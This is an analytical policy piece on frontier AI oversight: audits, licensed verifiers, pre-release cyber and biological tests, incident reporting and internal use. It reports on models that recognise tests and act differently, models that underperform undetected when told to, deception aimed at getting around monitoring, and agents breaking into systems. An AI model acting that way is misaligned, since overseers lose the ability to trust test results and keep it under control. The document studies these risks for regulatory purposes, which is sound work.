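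The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but companies could abuse it. A company that offers poor pay or awkward terms may find no evaluator and still release its model. The AI Office would have to judge whether the company had searched seriously.

The Code does not require an outside audit of whether a company follows its framework. Signatories review that themselves, normally at least once a year.

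### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

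1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

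Banks and other large companies arrange their controls in much the same way. The structure is sound within limits, since a worried auditor can tell someone other than the managers who want to launch the model. It also covers Meta, which rejected the EU's Code.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. The external auditor reports to the board committee, so a regulator might never learn of a bad result. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

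### What the states require

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require audits. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how much they took part in assessing each model, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that they took no part.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year from January 1, 2028, but only to check whether the developers comply with their own frameworks.

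California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations", with criteria for approving them due by May 1, 2027. In a lawsuit over harm from a developer's AI, an audit under the law is relevant to liability but does not settle it. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and reporting that start in 2029. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), describes these rules as minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. A later law that requires audits could therefore use the register.

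Under a provision that the Massachusetts Senate approved in July 2026, developers of the strongest models would need outside evaluators to test them for catastrophic risk. Illinois does not require outside tests of the models themselves. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no similar provision. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators were still working on the bill in early December. The bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027.

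### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a pending US federal bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

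| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and reports on risks from internal use |
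| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years falls far below the states' revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the bill. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but lowering them would require a new law.

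A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. An auditor would still check the company against its own framework, but that framework would have to meet the minimum requirements, which is a significant advance on the state laws.

The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted material and speak to staff. The report must cover any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California and New York do not require unredacted copies of the documents that companies publish under their laws.

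Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

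### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

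The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

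The standard for "acceptable" risk is the weakest part of this design. A company meets it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. Few people would call that risk acceptable. The Under Secretary could demand better methods from verifiers but could not easily change the statute's definition of acceptable risk.

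A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both take the full time allowed, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

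The order also covers modified copies of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations could lead to ten years in prison. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might no longer be able to use export controls as they did against Anthropic's models in June 2026, depending on their stated reasons. The bill would also block closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

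### California's AB 1

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. The pending bill would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from her office, cites the previous summer's loss-of-control incidents as the main reason for the bill. It is unclear whether any of these incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about them.

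According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports AB 1, the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. The law would therefore cover many more developers, but its strongest duties would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

These large developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, whom the state would assign to work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could follow a decision as the company makes it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after first warning that the model might have Critical cyber abilities. An embedded evaluator could have raised objections during those weeks, whereas a yearly auditor might have arrived months later.

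Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. Mowshowitz describes this part of the bill as an emergency shutdown power.

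The bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. This means AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems, which could make abilities grow faster than people can test them. Including it would be a considerable change from SB 53, which ties catastrophic risk to deaths, injuries or property damage. It also helps explain the rule on internal use, because a model can speed up research without being released to customers. It will be hard to decide which work should count. Developers already use models to write code for experiments, and a definition that covered all such work would give evaluators little help in deciding when to worry.

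The bill has unusually strong backing for one so new. Mowshowitz reports that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and the state attorney general is a formal co-sponsor. Several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have welcomed it, though not on behalf of their companies. The bill follows a September 18 executive order in which Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. AB 1 may take some time to have any effect. Moses notes that California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, and that adding an urgency clause to make a law take effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote.

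### Too few evaluators, and who should pay them

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. One pitfall is that few people can do the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 companies each release three models a year that need outside tests, and that for each model, five specialists spend 20 business days on each of the Code's four listed risks. The tests would take 18,000 working days a year, or about 80 people working full time. Even 80 could be hard to hire, because some must understand both pathogens and language models, companies may all want them in the same month, and AI developers recruit from the same small group.

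The FRONTIER Act seems designed for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough of them. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. This protection should attract new firms, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, and the threat of losing the license would have to replace it.

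The conflict of interest over pay is harder to solve. A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one, even if the fee never depends on the findings. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

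The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each change helped. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging a safety framework. Still, the results favor AB 1, under which the state assigns the evaluators, over the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose from a list of licensed firms.

One danger of embedding evaluators is that people who work in a company every day may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Regulators who station examiners inside large banks face the same problem. Moving evaluators between companies would help, but they would then spend months learning each new company's systems.

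### Secrets and paperwork

An evaluator with full access can leak model weights worth billions of dollars or instructions for attacks. The FRONTIER Act would let a large developer make auditors work on its premises and restrict what they write down or copy. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The bill is stricter with very large developers, whose security rules for verifiers must be narrowly tailored. The verifier's report must also describe any material limit on access. Extending that disclosure rule to ordinary audits would add little burden.

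Audits may also become a formality. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers must publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it covered their tools. Frontier developers would have less discretion, since compute and spending largely determine who falls under the rules.

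A frontier audit could still amount to checking a company's documents against its promises. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having verifiers judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding. AB 1 relies on people who are present while the company tests and uses its models. Both approaches seem better than a yearly compliance check, provided that the outsiders can run their own tests. If they can only read the company's results, any mistakes in those results will carry over into their conclusions.

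## What pre-release tests can and cannot show

Even an independent tester with full access to a model learns only part of what a regulator wants to know. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers did not bring it out. A developer trying to show that its model is below a capability threshold has to rely on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

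In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The model failed to complete one of them, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems. A newer version of the model later solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

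The same two versions solved the other range, The Last Ones, in three and six of ten attempts. Chance could explain this difference, since two equally capable models that each solve a little under half of their attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Long tests are expensive, so testers seldom run enough of them to rule out chance.

### How attempts, tools and spending change a score

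A model's score depends on how the tester counts attempts. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the OpenAI model solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios (64%) at least once. Its later report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate on the same benchmark as 27%. The settings may have differed slightly, but both figures can be right because the model solved some scenarios only occasionally. The 64% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the 27% figure matters more if defenders will react to the first attempt.

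Test results also depend on the tools and prompts a model is given. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their models solved 29% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. Later that year, Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* by giving a model standard hacking tools, a planning step and several attempts at each exercise. They also used newer models, so these additions explain only part of the gain.

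The largest measured effects in 2026 came from letting models work for longer. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can process. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two AISI ranges and found that performance kept rising with the logarithm of this limit. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

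On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 10 million tokens to 80 million adds 15. Adding another 15 requires a total budget of 640 million. An attacker with money can therefore get more from a model than a tester with a small budget, but each further gain of the same size costs much more than the last.

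The Decoder reports that larger token budgets helped most when a model could check its own work, for instance by running an exploit, and that scores on a medical benchmark stopped rising within the standard budget. AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest attacks, which are often the ones a regulator most wants to know about. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones, so tests using a limit that was ample for last year's model may understate what this year's can do.

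### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber range so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network followed many standard defensive practices. The builders had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

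AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off and without internet access.

| Model | Release | Runs solved | Median time per solution | Median cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs; an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

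The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence, but a model that succeeds 78% of the time would also produce that result in about one of every 20 sets of 12 runs.

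GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A configuration mistake also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about breaking into one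 from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

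Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion, but they don't suggest that the model can break into every system. On challenges involving real software and hardware, it solved 39% of those rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 14% of the Easy challenges, slightly less than its share of the Hard ones, so human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve.

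### A threshold that is a year old

In December 2025, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A company could reasonably have made completing it the threshold for its top cyber tier. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack the following April. By September, OpenAI was selling a model that could compromise a much better defended network in test conditions. A company still using the old threshold would have put that ability in the same tier as the ability to attack a weakly defended network.

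Forecasts made in 2025 would not have helped much, because AI cyber capabilities grew faster than expected. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend. These figures are rough, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

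A risk tier defined by an ability should last longer than one defined by a test score. One half of OpenAI's definition of its Critical tier covers new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The Zero Energy test fits that half fairly well, while OpenAI's browser tests mostly concerned the other half, which covers finding unknown flaws. The wording stays usable as long as someone can build a test hard enough to apply it. But Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

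The NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027. A regulator that decided in 2025 that open models posed little cyber risk would need to reassess that decision well before the end of 2027.

Longer runs also affect thresholds based on training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, estimates that a developer can get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute if the model uses about 25 times as much compute when it runs. If that held for Zero Energy, a $168 attack would cost about $4,200 with the smaller model, which many criminal groups could afford. It probably wouldn't hold completely, because performance eventually levels off and larger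 models have a bigger advantage on long tasks. Training compute still matters, but a model just below a legal threshold may perform nearly as well as one above it if the user spends enough on running it.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

The AI Security Institute tests models with safeguards off to measure their maximum capability. These tests show what a model could do for someone who had stolen its weights or found a way around its refusals. Testing with safeguards on shows how hard it is to get that help from the product customers use. The Zero Energy result shows only what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

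Refusal rates only partly measure how well a model's safeguards resist misuse. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from a fixed set of attempts, but a determined attacker whose prompt fails will write another. A better measure is how long a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. Despite this improvement, they had found such a jailbreak in every system they tested.

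For a closed model, a regulator needs test results both with and without safeguards, since strong safeguards can justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without them. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards should count for much more.

### Models that recognize a test

Other tests measure how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive its user or ignore a restriction. Their results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. For example, a model might break rules in 5% of the situations it believes are real but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, testers will see violations in only 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate.

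Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The figure for the human comparison group was 92%.

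In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research, OpenAI and other organizations, found some evidence that a model can not only recognize a test but also behave differently because of it. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

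A model's ability to recognize tests mostly casts doubt on reassuring results. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Good behavior might be how the model usually acts, or only how it acts under observation. Low capability scores are also open to doubt, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to, although nobody has shown that it does this unprompted in ordinary tests.

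### The limits of biological tests

Testers cannot responsibly ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, so biological tests rely on substitutes. Written questions are the cheapest. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asks how to solve practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

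Such a model would not necessarily turn a novice into a capable virologist. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic material.

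Only four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though even that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

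The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent at the whole process, and that scores on written questions can exaggerate practical help. It cannot rule out a moderate effect. A trial would need roughly 860 participants, more than five times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. The trial also provides little evidence about how much the models help trained biologists, who might benefit more from the same answers.

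Such trials are also too slow for most release decisions. This one took a summer of laboratory work, and the results came out in 2026, after developers had replaced the models it tested. A company that allows 20 business days for testing, the example given in the EU Code, could not run a trial like this for each release. It would have to combine written questions with results from older trials and judge how much more capable the new model is than the models in those trials.

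### What testers say would help

Testers want more time with models before release. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker explains that they often have only a short window to learn as much as possible. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, four days would be enough for only two consecutive runs. Testers can run many copies at once, but that doesn't help if they find a configuration mistake on the last day and have to start again.

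They also want larger budgets and access to versions without safeguards. The AI Security Institute criticizes reducing a model's ability to a single number, because that hides how much compute the testers allowed. A graph of success against compute would be more useful to a regulator. If the curve is still rising when the testers stop, the final score is probably too low.

More realistic tests would help with a different problem. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. The government ran weekly sessions in which specialists used frontier models to search its own public code for vulnerabilities. Such sessions show whether a model is useful on real software, but they cannot safely show what an attacker would do next. AISI said in April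 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had no defenders.

Published reporting standards would be cheaper than any of this. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed one, *STREAM*, for chemical and biological tests. Under *STREAM*, developers should explain which danger a test is meant to measure, show sample questions, describe how they brought out the model's abilities, compare the result with human performance, and state in advance which results would change their conclusion. With that information, an outsider could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. The EU Code calls for much of this information in confidential reports to the AI Office, while the American state laws let developers publish a summary that omits most of it.

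## Monitoring and incident reporting after release and during internal use

A pre-release test covers one version of a model, with the tools it had at the time, but developers keep changing the product after release. A chatbot that could only answer questions in May may be able to browse the web and run programs by July, and customers may connect it to systems that the testers never considered. Companies also use many models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. The EU and the three American states therefore impose duties that continue after release, and California's law expressly covers internal use.

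### Updates, monitoring and stolen weights

As CSET points out, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must repeat the risk assessment before a significant update. An update can be significant without retraining, for example if the model gains new tools or can work longer on each task. A signatory may also have to revise its report to the AI Office after a serious incident or near miss.

Between updates, the company must watch for problems. Signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also give users and companies that build on the model a clear way to report problems. The European Commission wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, because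 the warning signs are often scattered and may be gone by the time the provider hears of an incident.

The state laws set no comparable standard for monitoring. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but a company that checked its records once a quarter could comply if its framework described that schedule.

Protecting model weights is another continuing duty. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code, a company must specify which attackers it is defending against, including insiders, and maintain protection until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available to download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little. California only requires large developers to describe how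 they secure unreleased weights and sets no minimum level of security.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Act's list does not mention cyberattacks, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

California's "critical safety incident", in the text that AGORA reproduces, means any of four events:

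1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

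New York and Illinois use the same four events.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
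| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the other harms | Same as under the Act |
| California | Any of the four events | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
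| Illinois (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and attorney general |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. Such an authority can act faster than the office that collects ordinary reports.

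ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. For critical infrastructure incidents and harms with a 15-day deadline, the company must report even a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. The first report can be incomplete, but the company must update it every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. California's form requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

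The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on March 1 and confirms it on March 10. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on March 4. In California, the developer could argue that it did not discover the incident until March 10, which would give it until March 25.

The states' definition has a serious gap for stolen weights. If a foreign government copied the weights of a model that could attack well-defended networks, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first event until someone was hurt. By then, officials would have lost time to warn likely targets. Earlier drafts of California's bill had a broader definition, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

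Each state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. States cannot use this option yet, because the unpublished federal testing framework reportedly does not require incident reporting.

### California's confidential reports on internal use

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a model can pose such a risk before anyone outside the company uses it. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally".

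Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The New York State Senate's amending bill allows a different schedule only if the state agrees to it, and the Illinois General Assembly's text has a similar condition.

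These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. This confidentiality is reasonable, since a summary could reveal an unreleased model or a weakness in the company's monitoring, but it leaves the office as the only outside check. The law gives the office no express right to demand the full assessment behind a summary, and a developer that rarely assesses internal use will have little to summarize. The office does seem to be gaining some expertise, as someone who co-wrote the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now works there.

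California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no such provision for the summaries. New York's law lets its office share both. If a summary described a model with alarming hacking abilities, New York could clearly send that summary to a federal cyber agency, but California might first have to work out whether it was allowed to.

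### Does the EU Act reach a model that is never sold?

In the EU, a company has duties for a general-purpose model once it places the model on the market. According to Freshfields, this means first making the model available as part of its business, even for free. The Commission's guidelines list examples including access through a chatbot, a download and some kinds of internal use. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model used purely internally is exempt from these duties only if the work is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

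A model that a company uses only to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore be covered, because it affects the applicants' rights. A research model that helps engineers build the company's next chatbot is a harder case. The company could not build the same chatbot without it, but customers never use it, and the company could probably keep selling its current chatbot without the research model.

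Apollo Research concludes that the Act does not obviously cover internal models, but identifies at least four readings under which it could. Under one, a developer that makes an AI system available for its own use in the EU is "putting it into service", which would bring the developer under the Act. But this reading concerns AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models, and it would not cover a system that employees use only in San Francisco. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

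*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. That is sensible advice for a cautious company, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office could prove in court that the Act covers such a model. Its case would be weakest for a model that never leaves a laboratory outside Europe and strongest for one on its way to release, because providers must notify the Commission during training and assess risks throughout a model's life.

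The uncertainty will matter more as companies use AI for their own AI research. A company could keep its strongest model for that work and sell only weaker ones, and European officials would then know less about the strongest model than about the others. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by adding examples of research use to its guidelines, although only the courts can settle what the Act means.

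### Protection for employees who report dangers

When a developer uses a model only internally, its employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator about a problem. California bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

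Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, withholding each report from any director or officer accused in it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

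The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, even though companies often hire outsiders for testing.

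Unlike the duty to report incidents, the protection covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous smaller model even if the company had no duty to report it.

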